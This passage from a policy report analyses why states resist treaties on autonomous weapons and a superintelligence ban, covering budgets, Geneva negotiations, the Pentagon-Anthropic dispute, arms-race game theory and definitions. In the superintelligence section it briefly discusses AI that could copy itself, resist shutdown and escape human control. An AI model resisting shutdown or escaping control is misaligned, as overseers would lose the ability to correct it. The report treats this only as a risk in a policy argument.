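Armies lose some control in exchange for these advantages. A commander may be unable to call back a weapon that has no radio link, and its software may mistake a friendly vehicle, or a tractor, for a target. McKendrick thought that common sense alone would rule out lethal force with unpredictable results. So the militaries that oppose a treaty do want human control over their own weapons, but they object to a binding rule about how much control they must keep.

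### What the United States plans to spend

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, requested $1.1 trillion in ordinary funds and a one-off $350 billion for the financial year that began on 1 October 2026. Of the one-off money, $102.5 billion is for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The two largest parts of that are for drones and for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Military Times breaks down the drone money further, and the department's overview gives the two smallest items.

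| Part of the request | $ billion |
|---|---|
| **Drones and other unmanned systems** | **53.6** |
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against other countries' drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack ("contested logistics") | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |
| **Government-owned AI infrastructure** | **46.0** |
| **"AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified)** | **2.4** |
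| **Projects to speed up the department's use of AI** | **0.5** |
| **Total** | **102.5** |

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect much of this spending, including the money for defences against drones, for the trucks and boats that carry supplies, and for the many drones that will have human pilots. Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is clearly for machines that act with less human direction, and even that could include much that no one proposes to ban. So the budget is not enough to tell how much the United States would have to give up under any particular treaty text.

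The Pentagon is seeking far more money for drones, though it is unclear how much of the increase is new spending. Most of the money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests autonomous systems with the companies that make them. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the group absorbed the Biden administration's Replicator programme, which set out to buy thousands of cheap drones, mostly for use in the Pacific. The group had $225.9 million in the previous year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts its requested budget at $54.6 billion, probably the largest one-year increase for any American defence office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all the department's unmanned efforts for the first time, including training and maintenance, so some of the increase may reflect a change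 in accounting. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the military would handle "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years. Launching them in large numbers at once will require software to do much of the pilots' work.

Congress had not granted this money by late November. The one-off package would pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called that plan "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's own bill, includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about a ninth of the drone request. Of that, $3 billion is extra money for the autonomous warfare group. The committee objected to paying for weapons in one burst. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill,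 2027* justifies higher spending by pointing to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and criticises American forces for being slow to learn from recent wars. Neither document suggests that legislators would trade the drones for a treaty.

### The reasons governments give

Governments seldom say in Geneva that they oppose a treaty because they want the weapons. The United States has made several other arguments. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate, because states still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what problem a treaty would solve. This objection was fair then, but it has been weaker since the September 2026 report, in which every participating state accepted a description of the weapons, though one that left questions open. The American position on binding rules did not change after the report,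 which suggests that definitions were not the main reason for it.

The United States and Russia also argue that existing law suffices. A March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint gives this as the main reason both governments oppose a new instrument. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, as well as harm to them that is excessive compared with the military gain, and whoever launches a weapon must comply. McKendrick takes the argument further. She writes that the law already prohibits letting a machine decide whether civilian harm is excessive, because that decision requires a moral agent and a machine is not one.

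Critics reply that if the law already forbids these weapons, states would give up nothing by writing the prohibition into a treaty. A government that resists must either interpret the law more permissively than McKendrick does, or fear that the treaty would go further than the law. Both reasons apply to the United States. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. At the March 2026 talks, several states wanted binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American delegation would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

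This reluctance has some merit. A torpedo in the open ocean and a drone over a city need different amounts of supervision, and a rule that fits the drone could make the torpedo illegal for no benefit. But not all of the treaty's supporters want a single rule for every weapon. Speaking for Human Rights Watch (2026), Bonnie Docherty told the expert group that the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations was a valuable framework, and regulations can vary with the weapon.

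Critics also doubt that existing law assigns responsibility in practice. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some states see accountability gaps that new rules should close. The campaign Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that no one can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it, and that control depends partly on understanding how the weapon works. The United States answers that armies already train their commanders and test their weapons. Some armies probably do, and the critics want this training and testing to be compulsory for all of them.

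The United States was already claiming in 2020 that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. Its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, notes that one of the eleven guiding principles recognizes that the technology can help armies comply with the law, and describes missing such opportunities as a challenge in itself. Autonomy could plausibly reduce harm because a machine does not panic and an army can accept losing it, so it can wait until the target is clear when a frightened soldier would shoot.

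Russell replied that armies may use such weapons more often and in worse places. McKendrick credits well-designed systems with improving compliance when they are "used under effective human control", which is what the campaigners want a treaty to require. If she is right, such a treaty would preserve the benefit, and only a ban on all autonomy would lose it.

Russia adds little to the argument about existing law, but its conduct in November shows how little it would accept. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the review conference. Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the changing text is specific. At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer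 a commitment to a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. Delegates heard that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia would not agree to include prohibitions even in a document with no settled legal force, whereas a state willing to accept weak rules might have bargained over which ones.

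Israel and India have made less of a public case. Israel, which makes the Harpy, argues, much as the Americans do, that existing law applies and that autonomy may make attacks more precise. India has called a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto. Its hostile borders with China and Pakistan probably explain its position. But India's move from voting against the General Assembly resolution to abstaining suggests that its opposition is less firm than Russia's.

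Press reports place China in different camps. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying The Guardian, groups it with European and NATO states at the November conference, while AFP counted it among the states that abstained in October. China's own statements are more useful. In April 2018 its delegation told the expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. A Chinese working paper that month listed five characteristics of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they kill without regard to circumstances. In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones.

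China can sincerely support a ban on weapons that nobody can stop and give up almost nothing, because few armies want such weapons. It would lose much more under the rules that the Red Cross proposes, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. China's abstentions are consistent with a government that wants credit for supporting a treaty but has not decided how strict a treaty it could accept.

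### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has also refused a limit on autonomous weapons from one of its own suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

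In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The company sued in two courts. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that on 27 August a judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that only its conduct mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government can keep Claude out of the Pentagon, even though the California ruling still stands.

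The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic bears on the claim that existing law is enough. If the law already prohibited fully autonomous weapons, permission for all lawful uses would not have included them, and Anthropic's restriction would have been redundant. The Pentagon evidently thought the restriction limited what it could do. This does not establish that it meant to let Claude choose targets. Its stated objection was to a private vendor deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out, and a government could object to that without any such plans.

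### A game between two states

A simple game can model the incentive to build. Two rival states each decide whether to build a weapon or refrain, and neither can see the other's decision. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state, with State A's result first.

| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

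If both states refrain, each gets 3, because they save the money and neither has to face the weapons. If both build, each gets 2, because their advantages cancel out. A state that builds alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0.

If State B refrains, State A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's "dominant" strategy. The same is true for B, so both build and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would gain from a treaty that each could trust, but each would also gain from cheating on it.

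Some governments may not face this dilemma. A country with a strong drone industry might expect to win an arms race and value that at more than 3, so it would gain nothing from a treaty. The American arguments that autonomous weapons reduce casualties and make attacks more accurate imply that the world is better with these weapons even if everyone has them.

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, argues from history that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She also lists fear of vulnerability among the reasons major powers resist limits on military AI. Her exceptions are partial. States banned expanding bullets in 1899, but several colonial powers then argued that the ban applied only to wars among Europeans. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not ban its possession until 1993. However,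 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles that both had considered important. States can bargain over central weapons when both sides believe they are worse off with them and each can check on the other.

Now suppose that each state that builds has an independent probability *p* of losing control of what it has built, and that a loss of control by either state lowers both states' payoffs by 100. The disaster can happen only once, so if both states build, its probability is 2*p* − *p*².

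If the rival refrains, a state still gets 3 by refraining, but it now gets 4 − 100*p* by building, so building is better only if *p* is below 1%. If the rival builds, a state that refrains gets −100*p*, because its rival's project can still ruin it. If it builds too, it gets 2 − 100(2*p* − *p*²), which is better only if *p* is below about 2.04%. The table gives a state's results at four values of *p*.

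| Risk per builder (*p*) | Rival refrains: refrain / build | Rival builds: refrain / build | What a state should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 2 | Build |
| 0.5% | 3 / 3.5 | −0.5 / 1.0 | Build |
| 1.5% | 3 / 2.5 | −1.5 / −1.0 | Copy the rival |
| 5% | 3 / −1 | −5 / −7.8 | Refrain |

Below 1%, building still dominates, and the dilemma is the same as before. Between 1% and about 2%, each state does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither gains by breaking it, but so is mutual building, because a state that stops alone is worse off. Above about 2%, refraining dominates, and a state should refrain even if its rival is building. (Oddly, this ceases to be true above about 98%. By then the rival's project is so likely to destroy both that a second project adds almost no risk.)

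In the middle range, a state should refrain if it is confident enough that its rival will too. At 1.1% it needs to be about 90% sure, at 1.5% at least 51%, and at 1.9% only about 13%. A treaty with inspections would be most useful here, because it could give states that confidence. Below 1%, inspections would help only if they came with penalties big enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

The numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds depend on the ratio between the prize and the disaster. If the loss from the disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to about 0.1% and 0.2%. Leaders also act on their own estimate of *p*, so a state whose leader thinks the risk is 0.1% will build even if the real figure is 20%.

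For autonomous weapons, almost every military would put *p* close to zero. A malfunctioning drone can kill the wrong people, including its owner's soldiers, and a swarm could do so on a large scale, but neither is likely to ruin the state that launched it. The talks in Geneva therefore resemble the game without the disaster. The prospects for a superintelligence ban depend on whether governments would place themselves further down the table.

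### Whether any state gains from superintelligence

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks they should. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he writes that a nuclear weapon, however devastating, is an instrument, while a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. He thinks no technical means of controlling one is in sight. Whoever built it would cede power to it, and every state, including the builder's, would lose its sovereignty. No state has an interest in that, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. In terms of the game, Browne thinks that *p* is high and that the lone builder would not really get the 4.

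The conclusion follows if nobody can control superintelligence, but that is a forecast, and a government can reject it. Browne recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the test went ahead. He tells the story as a contrast, since no one has calculated that the risk from superintelligence is negligible. But in the same story, a wartime government accepted a very small chance of destroying the world to get a decisive weapon. A leader who thought the chance of losing control of superintelligence was equally small would probably make the same choice.

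Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, President Trump answered that America was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins". According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, he also said that critics were bringing up things that would never happen. The article, which is hostile to him, traces the same attitude through official policy. His adviser David Sacks justified the AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In an executive order that November, the administration compared the urgency of AI development to that of the Manhattan Project. None of this amounts to a plan to build a system that nobody can control, since "winning AI" could mean better chips, more customers or better drones. But a government that describes AI as a race will see any limit on the most advanced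 systems as help for its rivals.

The prize is also far larger. An autonomous drone helps an army win battles, but a controllable superintelligence could do the work of scientists, engineers, hackers and generals, and its owner might gain a lasting advantage over every other country. Suppose the lone builder gets 14 instead of 4, and its rival gets −10 instead of 0. Building then dominates whenever *p* is below 11%, and refraining dominates only above about 14%. A leader who believed *p* was 10% would refrain in the original game and build in this one. Browne therefore has to persuade governments that the danger is large relative to the prize, which is harder than persuading them that it is real.

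Companies are building AI too, and they already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models less capable than superintelligence. Most ban proposals would let them keep selling those models, so a ban threatens their future growth more than their present revenue. But investors have put in money largely for that growth, which gives the companies a strong reason to lobby against a ban. The first company to build superintelligence would also collect much of the gain, while a disaster would harm everyone. It would therefore take a higher risk of disaster to make a company stop than to make a state stop.

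Common Dreams cites Elon Musk's estimate of a 10–20% chance that things go wrong with AI, yet his company xAI is in the race. He may value the prize more highly than the game assumes. Or he may think, as several founders of AI companies have said, that someone will build the technology anyway and that his own version would be safer. The game leaves out this second possibility because it assumes that another builder always adds to the risk. A builder who believes he can overtake a more reckless rival will see his own project as reducing it. States can reason this way too, which is dangerous because every competitor can make the same argument about the others.

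On the other hand, a ban on superintelligence would not require any army to give up a weapon it is using. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. A government can prohibit a company's project without weakening its existing forces, and it can compensate the company. This makes restraint easier than for drones, at least until the armed forces depend on the most advanced models.

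The United States' $46 billion for AI infrastructure would give the Pentagon its own regional computing centres, some alongside its combat commands, and a "strategic training core". Much of this capacity will presumably run existing kinds of models. But a military with its own computers for training AI would have a stake in any rule that limits training.

States would also have to give up some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Nobody knows exactly how capable a system can become before people lose control of it, so a cautious treaty has to draw its line well below that point. The limits on training and research that Scher and colleagues drafted would rule out many systems that might have been powerful, profitable and fully controllable. Even if no state gains from superintelligence itself, every state with an AI industry gains from the systems just below it, and the most valuable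 of these are closest to the line. The claim that no state has an interest in superintelligence is therefore true of fewer systems than the treaty would prohibit.

States may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one leader believes that *p* is 0.5% and another believes it is 5%. In the original game the first will build and the second will refrain, and by her own estimate the second leader's country gets −5 when it could have had 3. She therefore has a strong reason to stop her rival by other means. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted something similar in 2025, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fujimoto and Benz describe it as a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The threat might lead a sceptical government to accept a treaty that it does not think necessary. It might also start a war, particularly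 if the sceptical government has nuclear weapons and does not believe the threat.

For now, military and economic interest in AI would obstruct a superintelligence ban at least as much as it has obstructed a treaty on drones, because the United States government sees more to gain from superintelligence and does not accept the danger. But governments could change their minds about superintelligence. The Pentagon's stated reason for excluding Claude was that the model might not perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. A department that objects to a model with two openly declared restrictions would object far more to one that ignored orders. If evidence convinced American and Chinese leaders that they were likely to lose control, each would have a selfish reason to stop, even without trusting the other. Better evidence about drones would not have this effect, because armies want drones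 more when they find their targets more reliably.

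## Defining what would be banned

In 2023 the State Department gave disagreement over which weapons the talks covered as a reason not to negotiate. Delegations have in fact proposed such different definitions that a ban on autonomous weapons could outlaw guns that navies have carried for decades, or nothing that any army is known to own.

### Five definitions

| Who | When | An autonomous weapon is one that |
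|---|---|---|
| United States (Directive 3000.09) | 2012, revised 2023 | can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention |
| Red Cross | 2014 | "can independently select and attack targets" |
| United Kingdom | 2016 | has nearly human abilities; anything less is only "automated" |
| China | 2018 | is lethal, needs no human at any stage of its task, leaves nobody a way to stop it, kills whatever the circumstances, and learns beyond what people expected of it |
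| Expert group | September 2026 | is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the person operating it |

*Banning Autonomous Weapons is not the Solution* (Dama, 2018) paraphrases, in much the same terms, the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The ICRC used its own definition for a 2014 meeting of experts, where it also listed the "critical functions" as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Both definitions depend on what the weapon does after someone switches it on, not on how intelligent it is. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes such weapons as a process in which sensors collect data, the weapon analyses them, and it applies force if they meet certain conditions, with no person involved at that point, so a very crude device can fit the description.

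The United Kingdom, by contrast, defined autonomy narrowly. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Wallach, 2017) reports that at the 2016 talks it insisted that autonomy implies something close to human capability. A working paper that China submitted in April 2018 is narrow in a different way, because a weapon must have all five of the characteristics it lists.

The expert group took three years to settle on its wording. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, traces part of the history in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. It also debated whether a weapon must perform all the listed functions or only one. These details affect which weapons the definition covers. If a weapon must identify, select and engage to count as autonomous, a government might have a soldier perform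 one of the three in a token way and claim that the weapon is no longer autonomous.

On the last day of the talks, before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, according to the United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A state therefore cannot exclude a drone by saying that it designed the drone for remote control, if the software can also find and attack targets on its own.

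### Five weapons

The table shows the differences using five weapons: a ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles, the radar-hunting Harpy, an anti-personnel landmine, a remotely piloted drone, and a "lock-on" drone, whose pilot picks out a tank before software steers it for the last few seconds.

| Weapon | United States | Red Cross | Expert group, 2026 | China | United Kingdom, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
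| Ship's automatic gun | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-personnel landmine | No | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Lock-on drone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | Only if it also has an autonomous mode | No | No |

No court or conference has ruled on these cases. The answers follow the most natural reading of each definition, and a government could contest some of them.

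The landmine is the oddest case. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines, while the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats anti-personnel mines as a specific case within its subject. Under the expert group's wording, a mine engages whoever treads on it, but it is a stretch to say that it identifies or selects that person. A mine has four of China's five characteristics: it is lethal, needs no operator, usually cannot be switched off, and kills a child as readily as a soldier. It falls outside the Chinese definition only because it cannot learn. The Harpy falls outside it more clearly, because it attacks only matching radars and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

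The lock-on drone gave delegates more trouble than the table suggests. The draft excluded weapons whose target a person has already chosen. Because people often choose several targets at once, such as a column of vehicles, it also excluded weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that debate, records that Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh's delegate argued that under the chair's wording, a person might define only a category, such as enemy trucks, and leave the machine to find the trucks. Under Bangladesh's wording, a person would have to choose each truck. Panama, Colombia, New Zealand and the ICRC also favoured moving "specific".

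The chair kept his word order but recorded an understanding that largely met the objection. Under it, a group must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and leave the system to find the members, the system remains an autonomous weapon. The Harpy is therefore still covered when its crew chooses only the type of radar. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, had found the same uncertainty in existing law (SIPRI, 2023). An attack must be directed at a "specific military objective", and lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets can satisfy this requirement.

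Ireland raised a problem that the recorded understanding does not solve. An officer might identify a column of military trucks and launch a weapon that reaches it three hours later. By then the column may have split up, or civilians may have joined it. The longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the officer's original judgement becomes, but the weapon still counts as one whose targets a human chose. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole and supported a Brazilian proposal to take time and circumstances into account.

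The delegates also debated the word "lethal" for years. It comes from the group's mandate, but Panama pointed out that it has no legal basis in humanitarian law, which also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage. South Korea wanted the description to mention lethal force. Under the compromise, a weapon that can kill is not excluded just because it is used to destroy an empty truck.

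### Too wide or too narrow

A definition based on what a weapon does, like the American one or the Red Cross's, covers weapons that armies already have and few people want to abolish. Wallach, who supports a ban, names the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome among the missile defences that any ban would have to exempt. He calls lethal autonomy a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a kind of weapon. Negotiators can define prohibited missiles by range and payload, but autonomy has no equivalent measurement.

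Wallach also describes a walking robot programmed to carry explosives to a military outpost and blow up. Before it arrives, the outpost becomes a field hospital. The robot contains very little AI, but it kills without anyone checking what is there. A rule that banned it for this reason would come close to banning cruise missiles, since the people who launch them can do little to change where they land. The governments that own cruise missiles would not sign a treaty with that rule.

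A narrow definition avoids this problem by covering almost nothing. Neither the British definition of 2016 nor the Chinese list covers any of the five weapons in the table, so a government could accept a ban based on either without retiring any equipment or cancelling a project. Such a ban might be worth having if it stopped someone from building a weapon that learns as it fights and obeys nobody. But it would not apply to the Harpy or to a cheap drone that hunts soldiers by their shape, which are much closer to what campaigners fear.

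### How much human control

Campaigners tried to avoid the argument over machines by defining what people must do, which they called "meaningful human control". According to Wallach, nearly all the states in the talks had adopted the phrase by 2016, though they did not agree on its meaning. Some thought a commander exercises control by specifying in advance what a weapon should attack, while others thought a person has to take part in selecting and killing each target as it happens. The crew of a Harpy has control in the weaker sense, because it chose the area, the time and the kind of radar, but not in the stronger sense, because nobody approves the dive.

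The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", avoids the word "control". An officer can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon that nobody can recall. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To put this into practice, it listed measures under which states should limit the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time. The system should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission without human involvement.

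The word "meaningful" was dropped from that draft, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session on 'the Retreat from "Meaningful"'. Turkey accepted the final text's wording on control and human judgement on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia's delegate said that states should decide the form and method of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. If each army decides what human control means, a requirement for it will not constrain any of them.

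Much of this depends on a narrower legal question, which is whether a person must verify each target. Humanitarian law requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is military. The ICRC maintains that only people can make such legal assessments, so those who activate an autonomous weapon must be satisfied at that point that every strike it might carry out will be lawful. Sari disagrees. An officer's decision that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object a sensor detects an hour later is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van. Somebody or something has to check the particular object, and when a weapon selects its own targets, only the weapon can. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, though the ICRC does not recommend banning them all.

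Sari seems right that nobody can complete the check in advance. The ICRC's position is more defensible as a rule about risk. If a weapon searches for military radars, its user can be fairly sure that whatever it hits will be a military radar when it searches over open sea for an hour, but not when it searches over a city for a day. This would explain why the ICRC emphasizes limits on time, area and type of target. Sari suggests that a weapon could break off whenever the situation requires a judgement beyond its abilities, though this would make it somewhat less useful.

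He would rather the states leave "context-appropriate" undefined than define it badly. That may be good advice for lawyers, who can develop the term case by case, but it would leave negotiators with a treaty whose central obligation the parties interpret differently when they sign.

### Two tiers

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This makes a wide definition acceptable, because a weapon can fall under the treaty without being banned. In September, Switzerland described the approach as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

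ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and unpredictable ones, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets and on the duration, scale and area of their use. The anti-personnel mine would be illegal, as it already is for parties to the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ship's gun and the Harpy would be legal within limits, and the rules would not cover the two drones with pilots.

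The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The treaty on landmines uses the same phrase, so many governments have already accepted it. The ICRC proposes this ban because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected, and a sensor that recognises a human figure may not detect that the person's hands are up. The ICRC also warns that police forces or criminals might use such weapons.

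The campaign group Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) had argued for the same prohibition while warning that it would not be enough by itself. A ban on targeting people would still allow a machine to attack a truck with people in it. But this prohibition would restrict armies the most, since soldiers on foot are among the most common targets in any war. A weapon that recognises them would be illegal under this rule even if it were predictable and worked perfectly.

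The September 2026 text has a two-tier outline but does not prohibit targeting people. The December draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. International law already forbids all of these. The ICRC warned in August that without its additions the text would "merely restate" that law. The states then weakened the text. As Human Rights Watch reported, they removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also removed those to design and development. The ICRC's category of unpredictable weapons depends on the concept of predictability.

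The text's unsettled legal status affected its content. The chair explained that he also cut a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring illegal weapons because he could not find a suitable verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

The two-tier approach has shifted the dispute from which weapons are autonomous to which autonomous weapons to prohibit. Delegates can now agree that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, because that label alone would not ban it. But states with weapons that might be prohibited still have the same reasons to object as they had to a wide ban.

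### Obstacle or excuse

Many campaigners suspect that governments argued about definitions in order to avoid a treaty. Wallach, who testified at the 2016 meeting, wrote that claims that nobody could define autonomy or meaningful human control "generally served to obfuscate, not clarify, the debate". Each side was looking for a definition that suited its cause. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States said it would rather identify general characteristics than fix a definition, because the technology was still developing. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but the work would never finish, since the technology will always be developing.

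Some evidence suggests that the disagreement over definitions was sincere. The states that wanted a treaty also argued over verbs and word order, and they had no motive to delay. It is hard to say whether a Harpy crew has chosen its target, and navies had good reason to ask whether a treaty would cover their guns. As late as October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed the definition among the main remaining disagreements.

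The agreement of September 2026 partially tests whether the definition was the main obstacle. If it had been, some objectors should have softened once they had a definition, but they did not. Turkey joined the consensus on the text but declared in the same statement that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report but saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. The phrases it reportedly objected to in November did not concern the definition.

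But the test is imperfect, since the states agreed on the description partly because it binds nobody. Portugal's delegate told the group that it had more flexibility because it was not negotiating a treaty. The states also left themselves free to change the description and exclude types of weapon later. If they ever negotiate a treaty, some of them will probably reopen the description.

Ireland's delegate said in September that looking for a watertight definition before negotiations was "futile", and the record mostly supports her. Negotiators usually settle a treaty's scope while they negotiate, when each government can see what it would give up and what it would get in return. Defining the weapons was a real difficulty for anyone who wanted to write a good treaty, but it was mostly an excuse for not starting, at least for the governments whose position did not change when the difficulty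 became smaller.

### Defining superintelligence

An engineer can test whether a weapon is autonomous by switching it on at a range and seeing if it picks a target. No such test exists for superintelligence, because nobody has seen a superintelligent system. Under the British bill, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could defeat the armed forces or other parts of the state. To prevent such a defeat, the proof would have to come before the system attempted it.

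Scher and colleagues therefore propose regulating the amount of computation used to train a model, which can be measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on two numbers. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), which it calls the Strict Threshold. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without asking permission.

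Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, if each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the draft would not allow a larger cluster outside a monitored facility.

The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues think that a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also point out that developers had already trained many models close to the best with little more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would make it illegal to train either model again, though people could go on using them. Scher and colleagues also expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect,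 so that a run at the limit would by then produce a better model than it did in 2025.

This is a version of the two-tier approach with numerical boundaries, which leave less room for disagreement than a standard such as whether an officer has "appropriate" control. Governments could still argue over what to count. For instance, if a company trains a small model on text that a much larger model wrote, it is not obvious whether the total should include the larger model's computation.

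A ban on superintelligence faces the same problem of breadth as a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban on "superintelligence" alone would be narrow, like the Chinese definition of autonomous weapons, and would stop no current project until somebody proved that the project would produce superintelligence. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be broad enough to stop much of the leading AI companies' present work, nearly all of which is on systems that are not superintelligent. The companies and governments with the most to lose would therefore object to the threshold, for roughly the same reason that navies object to losing their guns.

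### How better methods erode a threshold

A fixed limit on computation allows more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A definition of autonomous weapons does not have this weakness.

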